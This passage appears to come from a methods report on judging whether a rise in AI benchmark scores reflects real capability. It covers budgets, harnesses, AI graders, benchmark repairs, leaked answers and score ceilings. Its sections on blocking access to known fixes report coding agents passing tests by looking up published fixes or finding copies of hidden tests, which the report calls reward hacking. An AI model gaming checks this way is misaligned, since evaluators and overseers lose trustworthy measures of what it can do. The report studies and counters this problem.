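Time limits can affect scores more than memory does. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI models on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in two harnesses, OpenAI's Codex and the benchmark's own Terminus-2. At the standard time limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in Codex, and the smaller GPT-5.4 mini about 30 points higher. With limits 32 times as long, the gap closed for GPT-5.4 and shrank to 5 points for GPT-5.4 mini, so most of Codex's advantage came from speed. More than half of all failed attempts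 had run out of time. Under a tight limit, a new model can gain many points because it works faster or its provider's servers are less busy that day, even if it can't solve anything new.

Token budgets limit how much text an agent can process or write. In AISI's tests, models solved about 8% of the narrow hacking tasks only when given at least 10 million tokens, and each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. An evaluator who doubled the budget for every new model would see scores rise steadily even if the models were equally good.

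A token budget that is too small can make a capable agent look useless. *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) reports that one model succeeded at construction tasks in 1 of 48 runs with a budget of 115,000 output tokens and in 32 of 62 runs with twice that budget. In the failed runs, the model had used up its tokens before writing anything.

Larger budgets add little when the existing budget is already ample. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) reports that raising Claude Opus 4.5's budget from 8 million to 32 million tokens barely changed the result. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), a joint exercise on agent testing, likewise found a negligible improvement for one model on a hacking benchmark. Before rerunning anything, evaluators can count how many failed attempts ended because they hit a limit. If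 few did, a bigger budget probably explains little of the rise in score, although an agent that knows its budget may give up before reaching it.

Some evaluators cap spending instead, so a price cut alone could raise a model's score. In *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), a test of finding and fixing software vulnerabilities, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 11.0% of tasks with a $5 cap per task and on 19.2% with a $10 cap.

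Fixing the token budget helps rule out these explanations. AISI compares models on its narrow hacking tasks at 2.5 million tokens, and Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were still well above the earlier trend.

### Tools, prompts and repeated attempts

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models with three harness designs on GAIA, a set of questions that require an assistant to search the web, read files and calculate. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy differed by 28 points between the best and worst designs. That figure excludes attempts affected by a software fault. Counting them as failures reduces the gap to 14 points, so the treatment of technical errors matters as much as the choice of harness. GPT-5.5's gap was 6 points. The simplest design also had different tools from the other two, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the tools from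 that of the design.

Adding a single tool can change how models rank. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites results from SWE-bench Pro, a test of software repair, where adding a search assistant raised scores by 2.1 to 2.2 points and reversed the order of two models. Removing tools can also raise scores. The software company Vercel reported that its agent's success rate rose from 80% to 100% after the company cut the agent's tools from 15 to 2.

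Prompts seem to matter less for current models on simple question-and-answer tests. In Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, one open model scored between 74% and 80% on 198 science questions as researchers varied the prompt and temperature, and the differences were not statistically significant. The choice of hosting company affected open models' scores more, because some hosts cut answers short or returned errors. Hosts also served newer models noticeably worse than established ones, which could hide a real jump in the first weeks after a release.

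A second attempt also raises scores. In *CyberGym-E2E*, letting agents retry failed tasks with lessons from the first attempt added 5 to 7 points. An evaluator should not compare a two-attempt score with an older model's single-attempt score.

Studies disagree about whether the harness affects scores more than the model does. Zhang and colleagues tested three models in three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Changing the harness for a given model moved the score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within one harness moved it by 2.5 to 5. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, found the opposite across 54 benchmarks, where the range of model effects was 5.2 times the range of harness effects.

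The choice of models explains much of this. Zhang and colleagues picked three models with nearly equal leaderboard scores and included a deliberately bare harness, while Shi and colleagues compared models as far apart as GPT-5 nano and Claude Opus 4.6. A model and its immediate successor are often close in ability, so a change of harness could easily produce a rise as large as the one being investigated. But METR found no significant difference when it replaced its own general-purpose harnesses with Claude Code for Opus 4.5 and with Codex for GPT-5.

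### Graders that are AI models

When an AI model grades the answers, replacing it with a newer version can change the scores even if the answers stay the same. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), switching the grader of research proposals from Mistral Small 3.1 to version 3.2 replaced 59% of the proposals in the top 30%. The new version also gave 93% of proposals the same score, so it would have missed most improvements. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), upgrading the grader within one model family shifted essay scores by up to 13% of the scale.

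A grader can change without the evaluator's knowledge. *QuantiBias* (2026) reports that a hosted Gemini model labelled the same answers differently a day later, although the researchers had changed nothing on their side.

A change in the grader is one of the easier shifts to remove, because the evaluator can regrade both models' saved answers on the same day with the same grader. Regularly regrading a small fixed set of answers also gives early warning of such changes. *LLM Judges as Raters* detected four of five shifts by regrading a set of 20 essays.

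### New versions of a benchmark

In May 2026, Terminal-Bench (2026) announced version 2.1 of its benchmark, with repairs to 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0. Most combinations of model and harness scored higher on the new version. The largest gain was 12.1 points, for Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, but the typical gain was much smaller. Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 combinations on both versions and fitted the line

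score on 2.1 = 2.1 + 1.04 × score on 2.0

which implies a gain of about 4 points for an agent that scored 50% on the old version and about 5 points for one that scored 75%. The two weakest combinations scored lower on the new version. Since the effect varied so much, an evaluator can't convert old scores into new ones by adding a constant.

In 16 of the 28 tasks, the instructions didn't match what the grader checked. After repairs, pass rates on five tasks rose from at most 15% to more than 50%, mainly because the old graders had rejected valid solutions. Some repairs lowered pass rates. One grader no longer had the correct result to compare answers with and was accepting wrong ones, and the pass rate on that task fell from 53% to 37% after the repair.

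Twelve tasks had faults because software packages, websites or other outside resources had changed since the benchmark's release. A benchmark can therefore become harder without anyone editing it, so a score from several months ago may no longer be comparable with a new one. Rerunning each task's reference solution, a known correct answer, is an inexpensive way to detect many such faults.

Later versions changed more. Claude Fable 5 scored 83.8% on version 2.1 and 33.8% on Terminal-Bench 3.0, which has harder tasks. For version 4.0, the Terminal-Bench team followed Anthropic's method of running the tasks with ample resources and then choosing settings that did not affect the scores. Every task now has an eight-hour time limit, which leading models rarely reach. The team also fixed 19 tasks and removed 8. Removing a task that every model solves lowers all scores, while removing one that models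 refuse to attempt raises them.

Users can now tell from the version number what to do with old results. If the first digit changes, they must rerun the models. If the second changes, they can regrade saved outputs. If the third changes, the old scores remain valid.

### Measurement artifacts and better tools

Some changes in test conditions only correct the measurement. If a repaired grader accepts a solution it used to reject, or a container no longer crashes during a brief memory spike, the model's abilities haven't changed and its old score was too low. Other changes extend what the model can do. With a search tool, or enough memory for a method that used to crash, the same model can complete tasks it couldn't before. Zhang and colleagues regard such harness improvements as real gains, but not as evidence of a better model.

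If a new harness lets last year's model complete attacks it used to fail at, hospitals and power companies face a greater danger even though no developer has released a new model. A rule that triggers tests only when a developer releases a new model would miss this. But if a new model scores no higher than the old one with the same harness, the rise in scores isn't a jump between the two models and shouldn't raise the forecast for the next one.

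Epoch AI says a standard harness is usually enough to compare models, but finding out what is possible at the frontier requires the best available products.

### Rerunning the old model

To separate the effect of the new model from the effect of the new test conditions, the evaluator should run the old model under the new conditions and calculate the difference between the two models there. Zhang and colleagues recommend testing both models in both harnesses. Part of their experiment illustrates the calculation if GPT-5.4 stands in for the old model and GLM-5.1 for the new one.

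| | Minimal harness ("old") | Full harness ("new") | Effect of the harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 ("old" model) | 55.0% | 63.5% | +8.5 points |
| GLM-5.1 ("new" model) | 52.5% | 65.5% | +13.0 points |
| Difference between models | −2.5 points | +2.0 points | |

The score rises 10.5 points from the old model in the old harness to the new model in the new harness. The harness accounts for 8.5 of those points and the model for 2. In the minimal harness, the new model scores 2.5 points lower than the old one. With 100 tasks and two runs per score, Wang's noise model implies a standard error of at least 3.5 points for each difference between models, so neither difference is distinguishable from zero.

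METR used this control when it changed both its tasks and its testing software, re-estimating the time horizons of 14 models (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). A model's time horizon is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes half of the time. GPT-5's estimate rose from 138 to 214 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5's from 289 to 320. Comparing Opus 4.5's new estimate with GPT-5's old one gives a 2.3-fold improvement, but the improvement is only 1.5-fold when both estimates come from the new version.

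The revision also shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 to 131 days, partly because it lowered the estimates for older models. The expected gain and the observed rise must therefore come from the same version of the test.

METR also ran five models on the old tasks with both the old and the new software, and two of them scored significantly higher with the old software. This kind of check is fairly precise because it compares the two setups on the same tasks. With 89 tasks, five runs per setup and a pass rate near 50%, the standard error would be about 2.4 points if the change affected all tasks equally, so the evaluator could detect a shift of about 5 points.

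The control requires access to the old model. METR could not re-estimate some of its earlier models because they were no longer public. In that case, the evaluator can run the new model under the old conditions, or run a third model under both. Developers can avoid the problem by keeping the old model and its test environment.

Identical conditions may still suit one model better than the other. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens and sometimes hit the limits, while Claude Opus 5 used 6.5 billion. A developer wanting to avoid a notification could test a new model only in a harness designed for its predecessor. Evaluators should therefore also report the new model's score in the best harness they can find.

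Readers can check a comparison only if they know the conditions. Zhang and colleagues propose a disclosure card for the harness. A fuller list for judging a rise would include the following, for both the old and the new model:

| Condition | What to state |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | Exact version, and any omitted tasks |
| Model | Exact version, host, temperature and reasoning settings |
| Harness | Version, prompts, tools, and its handling of long histories and errors |
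| Machine | Reserved memory and processing power, and the shutdown limit |
| Budgets | Time, tokens, steps and money per attempt, and the share of failures that ended at a limit |
| Attempts | Number per task, any feedback between them, and the rule for combining them |
| Grader | Version, instructions and date of grading |
| Technical errors | Number, and whether they count as failures |
| Control | The old model's score under the new conditions, or the reason for its absence |

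## Checking for leaked answers and faulty tasks

Leaked answers or faulty tasks may explain a rise in scores even if the rise remains after the old model is rerun under the new conditions. Checking for them is slow because someone has to read tasks and transcripts or write new questions.

### How answers reach a model

Developers collect much of their training text from the public web, where many benchmarks and their solutions are available. A model cannot have trained on a benchmark that appeared after its training cutoff, the date its training data ends. Its successor has a later cutoff, so the successor's training data may include the whole benchmark. The score can then jump at the first release whose training data covers the benchmark.

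A model can also train on pages that discuss the test or the problems in it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task from the web framework Django whose hidden tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning reproduced a detail from Django's release notes, that the parameter was added in about version 4.1. Removing copies of the test from the training data would not have removed those notes. More such pages appear after a benchmark becomes popular, and a new model's training data can include those written since the previous model's cutoff.

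Contamination covers both kinds of training, but an agent can also find the answer during the test. Many software benchmarks use bugs that somebody has already fixed, and the fix may be on the web or in the project's later code history. A new model that starts looking for these fixes can find hundreds of answers at once, even if older models had the same access and didn't use it. Adding web search to the harness can have the same effect. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of leak for agents that answer questions by searching the web: search results that reveal the benchmark's name or a question's number, pages that reveal a question's context, and pages that contain both the question and its answer.

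Looking up a fix is not always cheating. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes an agent that searched a project's history for an earlier repair, as a human developer would. But searching only works for problems somebody has already solved, so a higher score from it is poor evidence of ability on new problems.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

Each task in SWE-bench Verified gives a model a description of a problem and the code from before the repair. Hidden tests then check the model's changes. OpenAI created this set of 500 tasks in 2024 by having experts remove faulty ones from an earlier benchmark. In February 2026, it reported an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

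The tests were too strict in 35.5% of the audited tasks. One test required a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so working solutions that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. For example, one original fix addressed three problems, but the task describes only one. Another 5.1% had other faults.

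If no model could fairly pass any of the 82 faulty tasks out of 500, the highest fair score would be about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so earning it fairly would have required solving about 97% of the sound tasks. But GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI judged almost impossible. These tasks were worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the 6.0 points by which the best score had risen in six months. They would explain a rise only if earlier models had failed them, and the audit does not report whether they did.

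OpenAI also tested whether models had memorized the tasks. It used GPT-5 to prompt three models for up to 15 turns per task, varying the prompts to draw out details. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced the original repair or specific wording for some tasks. When given only a task's ID, Gemini reproduced details of the task's description and the repair. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

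The 84% ceiling is an estimate, because the engineers counted extremely difficult tasks as faulty along with impossible ones. Later scores were far above it. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026) lists a published score of 96.0% for Claude Opus 5 and reports 96.6% from its own run with internet access disabled. A score of 96.0% means solving 480 of the 500 tasks, which requires passing at least 62 of the 82 faulty ones. The model may have memorized the fixes, or it may be good at guessing what the hidden tests require.

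### Scores above the share of sound tasks

SWE-Bench Pro has longer tasks of the same kind. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported that many of these tasks were also broken. AI agents reviewed the suspicious tasks and a researcher made the final judgement, counting 200 as broken (27.4% of the 731). Software engineers who reviewed the same tasks counted 249 (34.1%). OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

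A score of 80.3% means the model solved about 587 tasks. By the lower count, 531 tasks were sound, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. By the engineers' count, it passed at least 105.

A score above the share of sound tasks is a reason to investigate the passes on broken tasks one by one, but it does not prove that answers leaked. Some broken tasks have tests that check only part of the requested work, so an incomplete solution can pass. The agent review put 4.1% of the benchmark in this category, and the engineers put 9.4% there. If the model passed all of these tasks, they would account for 30 of the 56 passes on broken tasks by the agent review's count, or 69 of the 105 by the engineers' count. The engineers could also give a task several labels, so the true number of overly lenient tests may be higher. The model may also have guessed an unstated requirement, perhaps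 by following the naming habits of the surrounding code.

Faulty tasks had also made models score below their real ability. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89. Many repairs were small, such as limiting a test run to the relevant files, so not all 480 of these tasks had been unsolvable. When engineers corrected a task's instructions after the audits, a second engineer who had not seen the original instructions solved the task from the new ones alone. Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the remaining 642 tasks with network access blocked. Gupta and colleagues had measured 79.5% for the same model on the original benchmark.

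The two results come from different harnesses, but the repairs probably explain much of the gap. In one task, the hidden test expected the name "Sample", but the instruction led models to answer "Sample.app". No system had solved the task before the engineers stated the rule, and all five systems they compared solved it afterwards. As with the Terminal-Bench repairs, an evaluator should not compare scores from before the repairs with scores from after them. The 99.4% may also be partly due to memorized fixes, because the repairs were public before the models came out.

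For its audit, OpenAI chose Verified tasks that o3 often failed. This works well for finding tests that reject correct work, but tests that accept incomplete work are more likely to belong to tasks that models pass. Evaluators therefore need to audit successes too when judging a suspicious rise in scores.

### Blocking access to known fixes

The company Cursor, which sells an AI coding tool, tested how much models gained from looking up answers. Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, describes a rerun in which Cursor removed the projects' history and blocked the internet except for approved sources of software packages. On SWE-Bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, while the older Opus 4.6 changed by less than 1 point. The results on SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark in several programming languages, show what this does to a comparison of the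 two models at their highest effort setting:

| | Standard access | Restricted access |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.3% | 76.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| Rise | 14.8 points | 6.0 points |

More than half of the rise disappeared. Cursor has a commercial interest, since it promotes its own private benchmark, but its own model, Composer 2.5, had the largest drop on SWE-Bench Pro, from 74.7% to 54.0%. The effect also varied by developer. On SWE-bench Multilingual, the GPT models lost 1 to 4 points.

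Cursor also had an AI reviewer read the transcripts, and it judged that 63% of Opus 4.8's successes on SWE-Bench Pro came from a fix the model had looked up. Blocking access removed only about 16% of the successes (14.1/87.1). Apparently the model didn't need to look up most of these fixes, though it may have remembered some of them. Dan and colleagues saw a similar pattern. A frontier model copied published fixes on 351 of the tasks it solved, but it still solved 237 of these after they blocked the website that held the fixes. The share of copied answers therefore overstates how much copying raised the score.

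Gupta and colleagues at Amazon removed only the later project history and kept internet access disabled throughout. Before the removal, Opus 4.6 scored 57.5%, up from 54.6% for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. After it, Opus 4.6 scored 50.6%, below Opus 4.5's 53.7%. Cursor had found almost no effect for Opus 4.6, so the amount a model gains from leaked history seems to depend on the harness as well as the model. The prompt also affects the gain. When Gupta and colleagues told the open model Qwen3.6 27B to inspect the project history before editing, its score rose from 51.4% to 66.8%. Without the later history, it scored 49.7%.

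*Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) found the same problem in SWE-bench Multilingual. With the later history removed, Opus 4.7's score fell by 8.0 points and Kimi 2.6's by 5.0, and none of the eight models tested scored higher.

A newer model may look up more answers than its predecessor, or fewer. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu et al., 2026) used AI reviewers to examine 3,810 passing attempts on five benchmarks. On some SWE-Bench Pro tasks, the model had passed by knowingly exploiting a weakness in the test, usually by reading the known fix. The share of passed tasks where this happened rose from 24% for Opus 4.7 to 73% for Claude Fable 5, then fell to 11% for Fable 5.1. It fell from 68% to 0% between OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Access to the fixes may have differed between runs, so these figures do not establish that the models themselves changed. If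 newer models did become less likely to look up answers, the leak could hide a real jump, because the old model's score would include more looked-up answers than the new model's.

Blocking a known shortcut is also not enough, because others may remain. In one repaired task, Luo and colleagues had blocked access to the project history but left a readable copy of the hidden test elsewhere. The repair appeared to work when the recorded shortcut was replayed, but an agent found the copy in one of seven new runs. Evaluators therefore need to run agents again after a repair and read the transcripts of the new runs that pass.

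### Stable rankings and unstable rates of change

Leaked answers can badly distort the distances between models even when a benchmark still ranks them correctly, which is a defense developers sometimes give for a leaky benchmark. Suppose three successive models average 50%, 60% and 80% on a set of benchmarks, and removing the leaked ones changes the averages to 48%, 57% and 67%. The order is the same, but the last gain shrinks from 20 points, twice the previous gain, to 10 points, which is close to the trend.

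*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimates how fast the price of AI services fell for a given level of capability. It combines 4,605 benchmark scores into one capability scale, which depends heavily on ten benchmarks that connect older and newer models. Zhu could test nine of these for signs that models with the same overall capability scored differently depending on their release year, and six showed such signs. Contamination would produce this pattern, but so could other differences between models from different years.

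Removing the six benchmarks left the ranking of 496 models almost unchanged, with a rank correlation of 0.998. The estimated rate of price decline changed much more:

| Treatment of error in the capability estimates | Annual fall with all ten benchmarks | Annual fall without the six |
|---|---|---|
| Method chosen in advance | 40% | 29% |
| Statistical correction for the error | 53% | 30% |
| No correction | 59% | 32% |

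These percentages come from Zhu's logarithmic rates, which fell by 0.17, 0.40 and 0.51. With the method chosen in advance, the uncertainty interval for the change included zero, so the effect is clear only with the other two methods. The study measures how fast prices change, not how fast capability changes. The average capability gain hardly changed, but the estimated relation between capability and price became much weaker.

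The same caution applies to a capability jump, because the expected gain and the observed rise are both differences between scores. Both can be wrong even if the ranking is stable, so the evaluator has to recalculate them after removing suspect tests.

### Recall probes

A recall probe asks a model to reproduce parts of a test that the prompt does not contain. In OpenAI's probe, the model asking the questions had the correct repair and could have given it away, so another AI model checked the strongest cases for hints. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) describes a stricter procedure for SWE-bench Verified. Human experts reveal the problem description piece by piece, before the model can see any code, and check whether its answers contain task-specific details that the prompt has not yet included.

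Another common probe gives the model the first part of a question and checks whether it can complete the rest. *How Much Is Left Matters* (Anand, 2026) measured how often this probe falsely suggests a leak, using seven open models and recent competition problems. When the models saw the first 80% of each problem, they completed 6.2% of the 2026 problems exactly, although all seven were released before that competition took place. Competition problems often end with a short, predictable request such as "Find m+n". When the models saw only 40 or 60% of the text, they completed none of the 2026 problems exactly.

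The probe can also miss contamination. Other researchers had found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the problems in one mathematics benchmark when given the first 60% of each problem's text. A later model built from it scored only 2.6% in Anand's test. The further training may have removed the ability to recite the problems while leaving some of the advantage of having seen them, though Anand does not treat this as proven.

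A correct positive result shows that the model was exposed to the material, but not how many points the exposure added, since the model might have solved the task anyway.

### Fresh and rewritten questions

A score that depends on leaked answers should fall on new questions that no model can have seen. But a score will also fall if the new questions are harder. To tell these causes apart, the evaluator needs a second model that could not have seen the old questions.

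Suppose an old model scores 50% on the original test and 42% on fresh questions, while its successor scores 75% and 57%. If the old model's training cutoff is earlier than both sets of questions, its 8-point drop must come from harder questions or chance. The successor drops 18 points, and leaked answers could explain the additional 10. The successor's lead over the old model is 25 points on the original test but 15 on the fresh questions. With 500 original and 200 fresh questions, Wang's rule gives a standard error of roughly 4 points for the 10-point difference between the drops. With only 50 fresh questions, the standard error would be about 7 points, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

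This calculation assumes that harder questions lower both models' scores by the same number of points, which may be wrong. If a fifth of the fresh questions are too hard for either model and the rest are like the originals, a model that scored 50% on the originals falls to 40%, and one that scored 75% falls to 60%. The better model loses 5 points more, even though no answers have leaked. Evaluators should match the difficulty of the two sets as closely as they can, for example by having the same people write both and comparing how long people take to solve the questions.

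Rewriting old questions keeps their difficulty more constant, but it can miss leaked knowledge. In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) created 2,048 groups of programming tasks. Each had four possible answers, and the right one depended on a fact that a model could learn only in training. Singh trained two versions of each model, each on the facts for a different half of the tasks, and compared their results on the same tasks. Training on the relevant facts raised scores by 3.2 to 10.7 points. The gain was 3.2 to 10.3 points when Singh reworded the tasks, and 2.8 to 5.6 points when the tasks also had a different structure.

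Exposure had the largest effect on database tasks, adding 10.7 points on the original wording and 10.3 on the reworded version. An evaluator who compared the exposed model's scores on the two versions would have estimated the effect of the leak at less than half a point. Singh used fairly small models and repeated each fact many times in training, so the gain may be a different size in frontier models.

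### Training cutoffs, private tests and transcripts

If tasks are dated, the evaluator can compare a model's scores on tasks from before and after its training cutoff. A sharp drop after the cutoff suggests contamination, unless the later tasks are harder. *DistDebug-Bench* (2026), a test of diagnosing faults in distributed computer systems, reports correlations between a bug's age and the score that ranged from −0.11 to 0.06 across 13 configurations, so older bugs were not noticeably easier. This is weak evidence against contamination if most of the bugs predate the cutoff, since the model could have seen both old and recent bugs. Zhu had a similar problem because seven of the ten connecting benchmarks were older than nearly every model in the data.

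Private tests reduce the risk of a leak, which is why OpenAI recommends them. But running a test on a company's servers gives the company the questions, so the evaluator needs assurance that it will not train on them. Private tests also make it harder for outsiders to find faulty tasks. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) points out that OpenAI reported 73.1% for GPT-5.5 on an internal software benchmark, against 68.5% for GPT-5.4, without describing the tasks or how they were checked. Outsiders can't tell whether the 4.6-point rise is real.

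Reading transcripts is the most direct way to find answers that an agent looked up, but it reveals much less about memorised answers, because the model may simply write the correct solution. Reviewers can also disagree about what counts as a fair pass. When two members of Luo's team independently labelled 39 transcripts, they agreed on 34, but one was consistently stricter. To look for memorised solutions, *SWE Atlas* (2026) compared passing solutions with the original ones and found them too different for word-for-word copying. A model that remembered only the main idea of a repair would still pass this check.

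| Check | How it can raise a false suspicion | How it can miss a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Recall probe | The missing text is easy to guess | The model uses what it learned but can't recite it |
| Fresh questions | The new questions are harder | The new questions are easier, which offsets the loss |
| Rewritten questions | The new wording is less clear | The leaked knowledge also helps with the new version |
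| Scores before and after the cutoff | Later questions are harder | Nearly all questions predate the cutoff |
| Private test | Its tasks are harder than the public ones | Earlier runs exposed the questions to the developer |
| Transcript review | The model looked up a fix it didn't need | The model remembered the answer |
| Rerun with access blocked | The block also removes legitimate help | Another route remains open |

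### Reviewing the tasks that decide the comparison

To find out whether faulty tasks explain a rise, an evaluator needs to review only the tasks that one model passed and the other failed, because the rest don't affect the comparison. In the earlier example with 500 tasks, the new model won 73 and lost 51 (z = 1.98), so reviewing those 124 tasks is enough.

Suppose the review finds faults in 20 of the wins and 6 of the losses. That leaves 53 wins and 45 losses, and z falls to 0.8, so the remaining tasks give no good evidence of an improvement. The reviewers should judge each task without knowing which model passed it, so that they don't look harder for faults among the new model's wins.

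The evaluator should exclude the same tasks for both models. According to *SWE Atlas*, Anthropic screened its SWE-bench results for Claude Opus 4.7 in this way, leaving out problems that showed signs of memorisation. Screening can exclude too many tasks if it flags them because the new model solved them in the obvious way, since a capable model will often come up with the same short fix as the original programmer.

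Others can repeat such a calculation only if they have the list of excluded tasks. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI published the results of both its audits but not its verdict on each task. He proposes that every leaderboard score come with the audit results and a second score on the tasks that passed.

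## Reading scores near the limit of a test

A test measures ability well across only part of its scale, even when its tasks are sound and no answers have leaked. When nearly every question is too hard or too easy for a model, a large change in ability moves the score very little. As a result, steady progress can look like a sudden jump followed by a stall.

### The S-shaped curve

Item response theory, the statistics behind many school and aptitude tests, relates ability to score with an S-shaped curve:

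score = sigmoid(slope × (ability − difficulty))

where sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Ability and difficulty share one scale, and a model whose ability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. The slope determines how fast the score changes around that point. In the table, the slope is 1 and each model is one unit better than the last.

| Ability minus difficulty | Score | Gain over the previous model |
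|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1.8% | – |
| −3 | 4.7% | 2.9 points |
| −2 | 11.9% | 7.2 points |
| −1 | 26.9% | 15.0 points |
| 0 | 50.0% | 23.1 points |
| 1 | 73.1% | 23.1 points |
| 2 | 88.1% | 15.0 points |
| 3 | 95.3% | 7.2 points |
| 4 | 98.2% | 2.9 points |

A trigger set at 12 points would fire four times in this series, although every step is the same size. It would also miss a real jump near the top. A successor to the model at 88.1% that improved by two units, twice the usual step, would score only 10 points higher.

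Taking the log-odds of the score, ln(score/(1 − score)), undoes the curve, so equal gains in ability become equal gains in the converted score. But it can't restore information that the test never collected. With n independent questions, the standard error of the estimated ability is

1/(slope × √(n × score × (1 − score)))

which grows quickly towards either end:

| Score | Standard error of ability with 100 questions (slope 1) | Questions needed to match 100 questions at 50% |
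|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.20 | 100 |
| 80% or 20% | 0.25 | 156 |
| 90% or 10% | 0.33 | 278 |
| 95% or 5% | 0.46 | 526 |
| 98% or 2% | 0.71 | 1,276 |
| 99% or 1% | 1.01 | 2,525 |

At 99%, the standard error is as large as the whole difference between one model and the next in the first table.

Lucky guesses raise the floor of a test above 0%, and faulty tasks lower its ceiling below 100%, which narrows the usable range further. On a four-option test where 5% of the tasks are impossible, the floor is 25% and the ceiling is 95%. A score of 90% is then (90 − 25)/(95 − 25), or 93%, of the way from floor to ceiling. If the true ceiling is 92%, the same score is 97% of the way up. Evaluators seldom know the ceiling to within 3 points, so they can't confidently say how far up the range a score near it falls.

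Test designers can widen the range by mixing easy and hard questions, which flattens the curve, but then fewer questions are at the right level for any one model.

### How many benchmarks have reached their limit

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examines 60 text-based benchmarks. It calls a benchmark saturated if the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score anyone can expect, and stagnated if they are indistinguishable but well below that ceiling. A capability jump can still show up on a stagnated benchmark, because a better model has room to score well above the others.

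Their saturation index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with the standard error of that gap:

index = e^(−(gap/standard error)²)

By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high saturation (0.7 or more), and 14 of those had very high saturation (0.9 or more).

The "nearly half" figure depends heavily on the formula for the standard error, however. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues calculate it from the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself. Suppose the top five models on a 500-question test range from 86% to 90%. The index is then 0.84, which counts as high, but the ordinary standard error would make it 0.02, which counts as low. When Akhtar and colleagues tried the ordinary formula, the order of the benchmarks barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% stayed in the same category. The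 index also uses the best score so far as the ceiling, so it can't distinguish saturated benchmarks from stagnated ones.

Age and number of questions had the most consistent relationship with saturation. Larger tests were less saturated, although this is partly built into the index, whose standard error shrinks as a test grows. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. Keeping a test private can prevent its answers from leaking, but the test can still become too easy as models improve. Hiding the test data made no measurable difference to saturation, but only four of the benchmarks were private, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

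### How METR turns successes into hours

Converting scores to a scale without an upper limit, to avoid the ceiling, can introduce the opposite distortion, in which a few results near the top of a test greatly change the estimate. The best-documented case is METR's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) at which a model succeeds half of the time.

METR pays skilled professionals to attempt its tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task. For tasks without usable times it relies on estimates. AI models then attempt the same tasks, typically eight times each. As METR explains, it fits an S-shaped curve to each model's results:

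success rate = sigmoid(β × (ln h − ln t))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and β is the slope. This is the earlier formula with ln h as the ability and ln t as the difficulty. The fitting procedure finds the values of h and β that make the observed successes and failures most probable, giving less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones. With h at 12 hours and β at 0.6, which is close to the fit for Claude Opus 4.6, the curve predicts these success rates:

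| Task length | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 15 minutes | 91% |
| 1 hour | 82% |
| 4 hours | 66% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 30 hours | 37% |

Because the curve is so shallow, small changes in success on long tasks change the horizon h a lot. If this model's success rate on eight-hour tasks rose from 56% to 66% with the same slope, its horizon would double from 12 to 24 hours. Another 10 points would raise it to about 55 hours. If there were 20 eight-hour tasks, a 10-point gain would mean succeeding on two more of them. The real fit uses tasks of every length, but the suite had only about 230 tasks, the shortest taking a second and the longest between 20 and 30 hours.

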